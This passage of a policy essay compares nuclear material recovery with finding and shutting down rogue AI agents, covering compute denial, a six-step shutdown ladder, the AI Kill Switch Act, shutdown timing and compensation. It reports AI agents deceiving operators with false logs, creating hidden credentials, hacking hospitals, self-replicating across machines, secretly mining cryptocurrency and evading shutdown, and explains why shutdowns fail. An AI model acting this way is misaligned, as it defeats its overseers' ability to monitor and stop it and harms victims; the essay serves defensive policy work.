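Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers for a related reason. They feared it would send those customers to other suppliers, where the United States could no longer see what they were doing.

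Ball emphasises that running a capable model costs money and takes a lot of computation, and he calls this the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. People who would deny ownerless agents all compute can reply that letting agents rent it legally gives up that limit. The comparison with drugs is also weak, because a drug dealer can hide the product and sell it for cash, while an agent needs working chips every hour it operates, and many of those chips belong to large companies that the law can reach.

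Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can prevent self-sovereign agents, but they say it affects how common they are. That is a large concession in this dispute, because a hundred agents hiding on spare machines would be a nuisance and possibly dangerous, while a hundred million with bank accounts and good credit would be a different kind of problem, one that nobody could be sure of reversing. An agent's clean record would offer limited reassurance, because copies that had behaved well for years could all change their behaviour in the same circumstances.

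A ban of this kind would also do less economic harm than Ball's argument suggests, because it would block useful work only when no person or company was willing to take responsibility for the agent doing it.

The case for denial is stronger for compute. Nuclear regulators similarly don't let anyone hold dangerous material unless a licence holder is responsible for it, however harmless the applicant seems. Ball is probably right that some agents would evade the ban and that refusing them honest work would give them a reason to steal. But an agent that had to steal compute or rent it through straw customers would grow more slowly than one with an account in good standing, and each theft would give somebody a reason to look for the agent.

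A ban on ownerless agents would still need much of what Ball proposes, because a provider can't refuse these agents unless it can tell which customers they are. That requires identifiers that lead back to a real person. Neither policy would affect an agent that misuses a respectable company's account.

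## Finding and stopping what is already running

Identity checks and payment controls will miss some rogue agents, just as guards and inventories miss some thieves. Nuclear security has separate arrangements for finding and recovering missing material.

### Recovering nuclear material

Article 5 of the physical protection convention, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints, requires each party to name a central authority and a point of contact for recovering nuclear material, and to identify them to the other parties. After a theft or a credible threat of one, a state must inform "as soon as possible" any other states that appear to be concerned. If a state asks for help recovering material, the others must provide it "to the maximum feasible extent" and ensure the return of what was stolen. These duties cover nuclear material for peaceful use, both at domestic sites and in shipment. However,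 Article 6 excuses a state from sharing information that would jeopardise its security.

The 2005 Amendment extended Article 5 to sabotage. A state that knows of a credible threat to a facility in another country must decide how to warn that country. If sabotage occurs on its own territory, a state must inform any country it thinks the radiation is likely to reach.

A version of the 1980 text for compute would have a gap. The point of contact deals with unauthorised "removal, use or alteration" of material, but states have to inform one another only when there has been an unlawful taking. The point of contact would deal with an agent that misused its operator's machines, but no state would have to warn another about it.

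Some governments also keep specialist search teams. The United States created what it now calls the Nuclear Emergency Support Team in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist threatened Boston with a nuclear bomb that turned out not to exist. Its scientists search with radiation detectors and rehearse with the police. Highly enriched uranium gives off little penetrating radiation, so searchers need some idea of where to look.

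Stronger sources are easier to find. In January 2023 a radioactive capsule smaller than a coin fell off a lorry somewhere along 1,400 kilometres of road in Western Australia. Nobody noticed the loss for more than a week, but searchers with detectors found the capsule within days of the public alert. The delay did little harm because the capsule stayed where it had fallen. A thief can move stolen material, but it is in only one place at a time, and the danger from the theft ends when the police have recovered all of it.

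### Six ways to stop an AI agent

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It orders the possible responses, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
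| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the agent and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
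| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers, so there is no single place to cut its power. Companies are therefore trying to build several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need.

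Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or anticipate a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

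The study identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's machines, uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved, and on-site backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This makes the last step, cutting grid power, less effective than it looks. Somebody would also have to turn off the generators, and anyone with enough access to do that could probably turn off the servers instead.

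The study covers only American authorities and considers a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines. It leaves aside threats to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Officials would turn to the grid only if earlier responses had failed. Those responses might fail because the developer refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons, or is unable to. The system might also have turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deliberately cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

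### An agent on leased machines

The study's main scenario is the clearest published description of a rogue AI running on lawfully rented compute. A mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's private model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a data centre. The licence limits what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its machines, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

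Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the company's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

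Measures against theft would not help here, because the company lawfully holds both the machines and the weights. The identity check even helps the agent, because the company's good reputation makes the agent's new credentials more trusted.

The lack of a legal power to cut electricity may matter less in this case than the study's conclusion suggests. The company could switch off its agent without a court order, and the data-centre operator could probably do so under its contract. Both would have good reason to act once they believed the victims. A court order would matter if they refused, and the company might, because switching off the agent would mean admitting that its product had broken into hospitals. But the agent did most of its damage in the weeks before anyone who could stop it knew what it was doing.

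The data-centre operator could then start with its billing records, using them to list everything charged to the company, including anything the agent had added, and freeze the account. The records would not show machines at other providers, and the agent would keep its access to each victim's systems until that victim closed it.

### Who hears about it, and who can act

Responders face different problems in the two fields:

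| | Stolen nuclear material | AI agent on lawful compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is notified | Named contacts in other states | Perhaps a regulator at home, but there is no comparable international list |
| Who has authority | The police and the state's nuclear authority | The holder of the machines, while officials may need a court order |
| How responders find it | Informants, inventories and radiation detectors | Job logs, billing records and network traffic |
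| Whether stopping one site ends it | Yes, if all the material is there | Only if there are no copies elsewhere |

Someone has to recognise an emergency before anyone can be notified. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising such incidents. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The report found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, which makes the judgement much harder than it is for a nuclear operator that finds a container missing.

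The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades incidents by severity. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, several warning signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place on this scale. Its falsified records and real harm point to level 4, but it came out of a company's internal test, and the scale mostly covers incidents in products.

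Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and regularly practise escalation procedures. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track compute. Some American state laws now impose reporting duties, but these are patchy. A March 2026 commentary in Fortune described a Chinese AI agent that had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, an incident that no law required anyone to disclose. The victim may also discover an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

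China has begun to plan for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan did not fully settle who had authority to do what.

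### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down completely. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The draft is dated 13 July, so its sponsors had started work before they could have known about OpenAI's role.

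Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

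The bill would probably not cover the agent on leased machines. It applies to companies that offer others a model developed with over $100 million of compute and that earn at least $500 million a year from that model. A mid-sized company is unlikely to earn that much, and a data-centre operator that only leases out capacity does not offer a model. The developer might qualify, but it does not control the agent. The Secretary could narrow this gap through the annual updates that the bill requires to its definitions of covered companies and technology.

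Another difficulty is that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI no longer had.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. That is a little unfair to this bill, which would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their models and would let the government check that they had obeyed an order. The criticism is stronger when the model runs on someone else's machines. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think it is dangerously unclear even who would use a kill switch, what it would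 turn off and when its use would be justified.

The government already has some ways to restrict AI companies quickly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models about a month before the bill appeared. But such an order works through a company that can control access to its model, so it would not stop a copy outside the company's control.

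### Rehearsing a response

Nuclear operators and authorities rehearse their plans for responding to theft and sabotage. Governments have much less practice with rogue AI, although RAND has run exercises on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, starting in spring 2025, with 50 places filled by analysts and current and former officials. The players acted as members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

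The game began after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further aggression. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not easily do both, but they identified some steps worth taking in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Because responding to a rogue AI would require cooperation, players in every session wanted a channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis.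 For stolen nuclear material, Article 5 already provides one, since China and the United States are both parties to the convention.

Players also wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. They doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous systems, and worried about how shutting down others would affect the public. In one session, they noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that responders would use to coordinate.

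We can learn a lot from these sessions about what officials would ask for, but little about what would work. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread almost everywhere, so a targeted shutdown looked almost hopeless. An exercise about one agent in one data centre would test more ordinary things, such as whether anyone answers the operator's emergency number at night.

### Finding the right machines

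Investigators have no equivalent of a radiation detector that could identify, from the street, a chip running a rogue agent. Colgan and colleagues also note that the sites where such an agent could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where developers train models.

Tracing network traffic can also lead investigators to the wrong machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through another company's service, so a victim who traced an attack to its apparent source could have found the relay instead of the machines running the model. Switching off the relay would interrupt that attack, but the agent could still find another route.

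Providers are in the best position to search because they know which customer is using each machine. Governments could require them to keep records of this that they can search within minutes, and to staff a contact point at all hours. An investigator with an address could then find the customer and the customer's other machines without reading everybody's data. Finding copies at other providers would require those companies to cooperate just as quickly.

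### When a shutdown works

Whether a shutdown succeeds depends mainly on time. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Adding the time needed to carry out the order gives a simple condition:

time to find + time to order + time to switch off < time to re-establish elsewhere.

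If a provider needs 20 minutes to find the agent, 5 to decide and 1 to disconnect it, the response takes 26 minutes, less than the roughly 54 minutes that each copy took in Palisade Research's chain of four machines. If the decision needs a court order that takes two days, the agent could make more than 50 copies in sequence before anyone acts, assuming it keeps finding easy targets.

An agent that cannot break into suitable machines might have to rent them under a false name. If renting took eight days, even a court order that takes two days would arrive in time. Customer checks, like limits on outgoing traffic, are therefore useful because they give responders more time.

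Responders' time to contain an agent starts running out when it first tries to move, which may be long before anybody notices. Once the agent has placed a working copy elsewhere, cutting power to its original machine won't stop it, however quickly that happens. Responders should therefore look for other copies before they assume that a shutdown has worked.

If defenders find several copies of a rogue AI, they need to stop them at nearly the same time, or any left running can replace the ones that were stopped. Police operations against networks of hijacked computers offer a guide to this, which nuclear recovery does not. In January 2021, police in several countries jointly took over the servers behind one such network, Emotet, but it was active again before the end of the year.

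Disconnecting an agent from the network is usually a better first step than cutting power to the machine it runs on. Disconnection stops the agent from sending out copies or commands and leaves the machine's memory intact for investigators. The provider can also reverse it in seconds if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

### Paying for mistakes

A wrong decision can be expensive for a lawful customer. Suppose that pausing an innocent account for an hour costs its owner $20,000, while pausing a rogue agent prevents $10 million of harm. If *p* is the probability that the account is rogue, a pause is worthwhile when

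*p* × $10,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $20,000,

which means when *p* is above about 0.2 per cent. That is roughly the probability for a flagged account in the earlier example of a provider that screens 100,000 customers. Pausing all 5,000 or so flagged accounts would cost innocent customers about $100 million and prevent about $95 million of harm, so even a little more evidence about each account would make the pauses worthwhile.

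Shutting down a shared building is harder to justify. If it costs the other tenants $5 million, they lose that money whether or not the suspected agent is rogue. To justify a shutdown that would prevent the same $10 million of harm, officials would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the agent is rogue.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives little protection to customers. The AI company would have to notify users where practicable, but a hospital that relied on the model could not challenge the order, and the bill does not provide for compensation. Only the company could challenge the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The Secretary would at least have to consider the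 risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

If the agent really was rogue, the company that deployed it should pay, including for its neighbours' losses. Similarly, nuclear liability law generally holds a plant's operator liable for an accident without proof of fault. The company could recover part of the money from the developer if a defect in the model caused the problem.

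If the government ordered a shutdown by mistake, the public should compensate those who lost money, because the order was meant to protect the public. Compensation would also give officials a reason to choose the narrowest measure that would work. The money should come from a general fund, since an agency that had to pay from its own budget might wait too long to act.

Providers' own mistakes are harder to deal with. If a provider had to cover every customer's losses, it would rarely pause anyone, because most of the harm it prevented would have fallen on other people. If it paid nothing, it might cut off small customers carelessly. A reasonable compromise would protect providers from liability if they acted in good faith and reviewed each pause within hours, and compensate customers from a levy on rented compute. Split equally, the $100 million of losses in the example would come to $1,000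 for each of the provider's 100,000 customers. That is a lot for a student who rents one chip for a weekend, so the levy should rise with compute use.

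## How well nuclear denial has worked, and how much of that rested on scarcity

No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, but security controls may not be the main reason. Bomb material is scarce, and few groups have seriously tried to get it.

### What the trafficking database contains

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control, from thefts to contaminated scrap metal. Countries reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

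| Connection to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |

Only 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which could contaminate a street but not cause a nuclear explosion.

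Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was close to 70 per cent. According to Physics Today, nobody has recovered the material from more than half of the transport thefts.

These totals are a minimum, because reporting is voluntary. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. According to *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking* (Zaitseva 2007), the United States had reported three incidents by the end of 2005, while a University of Salzburg database listed 180 American thefts and losses.

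### How much weapons-usable material police have seized

Zaitseva and Steinhäusler (2014), in *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region*, list the credible cases since 1992 in which people illegally possessed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. They count 19 cases, though their table has only 18, and put the total at 19.6 kilograms, more than 16 of which turned up in Russia. Based on the enrichment levels in the table, the uranium contained about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. Their older tally of 39 kilograms includes attempted diversions, and a single failed theft of 18.5 kilograms in Russia in 1998 may explain most of the difference.

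The IAEA says the last seizure measured in kilograms was in 1994. The Salzburg list includes two later seizures, 1.7 kilograms in Moscow in 1995 and 3.7 kilograms at Elektrostal in 2000, though Russia never confirmed the second to the IAEA. The largest seizure since 2000 was about 170 grams, in Georgia in 2003.

A list of seizures can't show what share of the stolen material police have recovered, because it leaves out whatever they never found. Some still seems to be missing. American and French scientists used forensic tests to trace three seizures of bomb-grade material to one Russian stockpile, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the most recent case, in Moldova in 2011, the smugglers said they could get nine kilograms.

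The largest suspected theft dates from the 1960s, when hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium seemed to be missing from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a private company in Pennsylvania. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, doubts that anyone will ever know what happened, but thinks the evidence favours a theft by senior managers on behalf of Israel. If they did steal it, they took many times more than police around the world have seized since 1992.

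### Thieves who needed a buyer

Many of the known thefts were discovered because the thief, or someone who later had the material, tried to sell it. At least five of the seven uranium seizures since the mid-1990s involved attempts to smuggle or sell the material. A percentage for all thefts would mean little because nobody can count the ones that were never discovered.

Zaitseva writes that sellers who went to Germany in the early 1990s mostly found security services and journalists posing as buyers. In Turkey, 25 of the 27 seizures from 1993 to 2002 came from police and intelligence work and two from customs. Turkey then put radiation detectors on its borders with Georgia and Iraq and recorded 48 incidents in three years, nearly all at those checkpoints. But most involved radioactive sources or contaminated material in scrap metal, not smugglers looking for buyers.

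These methods catch amateurs who steal first and look for a buyer later. Zaitseva warns that smuggling to order is much harder to detect. A rogue AI is more like a thief who steals to order, because it would use the compute itself rather than look for a buyer.

Police could still try a sting on an agent that wants to rent machines, by posing as a provider that accepts cryptocurrency and asks no questions, then watching who applies. But some of Germany's stings seem to have encouraged the nuclear smuggling they were meant to expose, and Germany banned the practice in 1996. An agent already running on its developer's machines would also have no reason to apply.

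### Removing the material altogether

Security at a uranium site can fail if guards fall asleep or insiders help thieves. Removing all the uranium eliminates the risk of theft there, so governments have spent decades reducing the number of sites that hold it.

Many research reactors originally ran on highly enriched uranium. Engineers can convert most of them to low-enriched fuel, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Conversion usually requires a denser fuel to keep enough uranium-235 in the core, and some reactors still lack a suitable one. After conversion, the old fuel can go back to the country that supplied it.

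*Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts 65 reactors converted since 1978 and well over 100 shut down. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Security Challenges and Opportunities* credits the United States with arranging the return or disposal of more than 6,700 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for over 260 weapons.

The weight of nuclear material removed is a poor measure of how much the risk of theft has fallen. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* points out that the risk is about the same at a building with 10 tonnes as at one with 100, since both hold more than thieves could carry. Removing all the material from a site, however, eliminates the risk of theft by its insiders and of mistakes by its guards.

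By the Belfer Center's count, 57 countries had possessed weapons-usable material at some point, and 30 of them had eliminated all of it by 2016, leaving 27. NTI now counts 22, but most of the apparent fall since 2016 probably comes from a difference in method. The Belfer Center also cites a 2016 NTI count of 23 countries with at least a kilogram, and on that measure the number has barely changed in a decade.

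The remaining material is harder to remove. About half of the reactors still using highly enriched uranium in 2016 were in Russia, which had stopped taking part in American-funded conversions. Much of the world's other material is held in weapons programmes by states that do not intend to give it up.

### The summits and the loss of attention

Four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 brought together dozens of national leaders. At the first, they endorsed President Barack Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and 30 countries promised improvements at home, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Creating a 21st-Century Nuclear*. The summits gave officials deadlines and, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), brought the IAEA's nuclear security office more money and higher status. They did not produce agreed standards for how well a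 country must guard its material, or any way to verify its promises.

Russia stayed away from the last summit. U.S. spending on international nuclear security had already fallen from over $800 million in 2012 to just over $500 million in 2016, partly because some of the work was finished.

Attention to nuclear security is at its lowest in decades, according to *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) by Roecker, a vice president at NTI. He says the subject has dropped from heads of state to lower levels of the bureaucracy, while rivalry between democracies and authoritarian governments dominates policy. NTI's index also shows security conditions worsening for the first time in the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear material. Stocks of separated plutonium have grown, governments disclose less, and violence has increased.

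Roecker thinks the threat is growing too. He cites:

- renewed interest in nuclear terrorism among extremist groups;
- more sophisticated attacks;
- governments that arm nonstate groups;
- the spread of nuclear power to new countries;
- the use of AI to plan or carry out attacks.

NTI exists to draw attention to such dangers, so we should expect it to sound worried. But the end of the summits and the cuts in American spending support its complaint about neglect.

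According to Bunn, American nuclear security has tended to improve after a shock, such as the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, before complacency returned. Industry resisted each new rule and seemed just as satisfied with existing security whether it was good or bad. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies holding bomb material, because it assumed they would guard anything so valuable. But the theft of enough uranium for a bomb could do far more harm to society than to the company. Similarly, a data-centre owner may lose very little when an AI agent on its machines attacks somebody else.

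Bunn also found that hearings, investigations and realistic tests sometimes brought improvements without a disaster. That is encouraging for AI, where the July 2026 attack was serious enough to get attention but caused no reported injuries.

### What the absence of an attack proves

One explanation for the absence of nuclear terrorism is that the controls worked. Russia provides the best evidence. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler report that uranium thefts from its nuclear facilities fell from 29 in the 1990s to four afterward, following extensive security upgrades. But the Russian economy also recovered, so workers had less reason to steal.

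Weak controls did not always lead to disaster. Bunn mentions an official photograph of 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium sitting unguarded on a trolley at an American airport. A veteran of American nuclear security told him that the only reason the country had not lost a weapon before 1973 was that "no one ever tried to take one". In 2007, armed men got through a 10,000-volt fence at Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They shot a worker and left without meeting the security forces.

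Terrorists may never have detonated a nuclear bomb because building one is too hard. A modern weapon is probably beyond them, but *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Morozov and colleagues, 2011) concludes that a technically sophisticated group could plausibly make a crude one if it had the material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) likewise describes access to material as the main bottleneck. Terrorists can't make plutonium or highly enriched uranium themselves, so most of the difficulty lies in getting hold of somebody else's. Guards are part of that difficulty, which makes it hard to separate the effect of security from the difficulty of building a bomb.

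The other possibility is that few groups have tried. Only al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo are known to have sought nuclear weapons systematically. In 2016 the Belfer Center found no public evidence of a serious Islamic State nuclear programme, although people linked to the group had secretly filmed the home of a senior Belgian nuclear official. Governments may have kept other attempts secret.

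With so few attempts, the lack of any success is weak evidence that denial works. If two groups each had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, both would still fail one time in four. Twenty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since at those odds they would happen only about once in a million times.

The nuclear record supports guarding the material, because everything else a terrorist needs is easier to get. It is much weaker evidence of how well the guarding works. The lack of attempts offers some reassurance about nuclear terrorism, but there is no similar reassurance for AI, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days.

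### Scarcity in numbers

The world has roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A significant quantity of 25 kilograms is about one fifty-thousandth of that.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Air and colleagues ran a mid-sized model on one older data-centre chip and a larger model on two newer chips. The table counts each chip as one H100, which overstates the older chip's computing power, and adds an eight-chip model for comparison.

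| | Amount needed | World stock | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium for one bomb | 25 kg | 1,250 tonnes | 1/50,000 |
| Mid-sized model | 1 chip | 15 million | 1/15,000,000 |
| Larger model | 2 chips | 15 million | 1/7,500,000 |
| Model that needs eight chips | 8 chips | 15 million | 1/1,900,000 |

Chips would be as scarce as uranium in this sense only if a single copy of a model needed 300 of them. Some of the most capable models may need far more than two chips, but an agent doesn't have to be one of those models to hack servers.

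The gap is also widening. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it is now around 45 million chips, and two chips are less than one 20-millionth of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, expected 100 million by the end of 2027. The number of chips needed for a given level of ability will also shrink as computation gets cheaper and models become more efficient.

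The comparison leaves out how much easier AI compute is to obtain than highly enriched uranium. Most of the uranium is under military guard, whereas anyone can rent compute by the hour. Most compute is also outside the leading AI companies, so even perfect security at those companies would not cover most of it.

Chips are easier to deny than uranium in one respect, because they don't last. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, whereas highly enriched uranium stays usable effectively indefinitely. A cut in chip supply would therefore begin to reduce the stock within a few years. But some owners retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a retired chip that still works could run an AI agent.

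### What removal could mean for compute

Highly enriched uranium could be removed from research reactors because a substitute existed. A reactor converted to less enriched fuel can still do research and make medical isotopes. Chips have no such substitute, since the same chip can run a hospital's software and then a rogue agent. Companies also keep buying more chips because they have so many uses.

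Chips that run only approved models might allow something like conversion. They would hinder an agent trying to install itself on a stranger's server, but they would not have helped in July 2026, when the agents were running on models OpenAI had approved.

More modest kinds of removal are practical. Manufacturers could take back old chips, as the United States and Russia took back reactor fuel, and destroy those nobody needs. Data centres could power down idle machines in a way that software cannot reverse. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, 9 per cent of the hours were idle or out of service, so an agent might use the equivalent of up to 900 chips without displacing a paying customer.

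Model weights are a better target for consolidation than chips. Companies could delete unneeded copies of their most dangerous private models and keep the rest at fewer sites, with fewer people and AI agents able to access each one. The Belfer Center argues that strict security rules encourage nuclear managers to give up material they don't need, because guarding it is expensive. Strict rules for storing weights could encourage companies to delete copies for the same reason. The rules would not affect weights that a developer has already published or copies that have already escaped.

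Consolidation has a limit even for private models. A company that removes its models from every unnecessary site will still keep its best ones on its own machines, near plenty of compute, and that is where the July agents were running.
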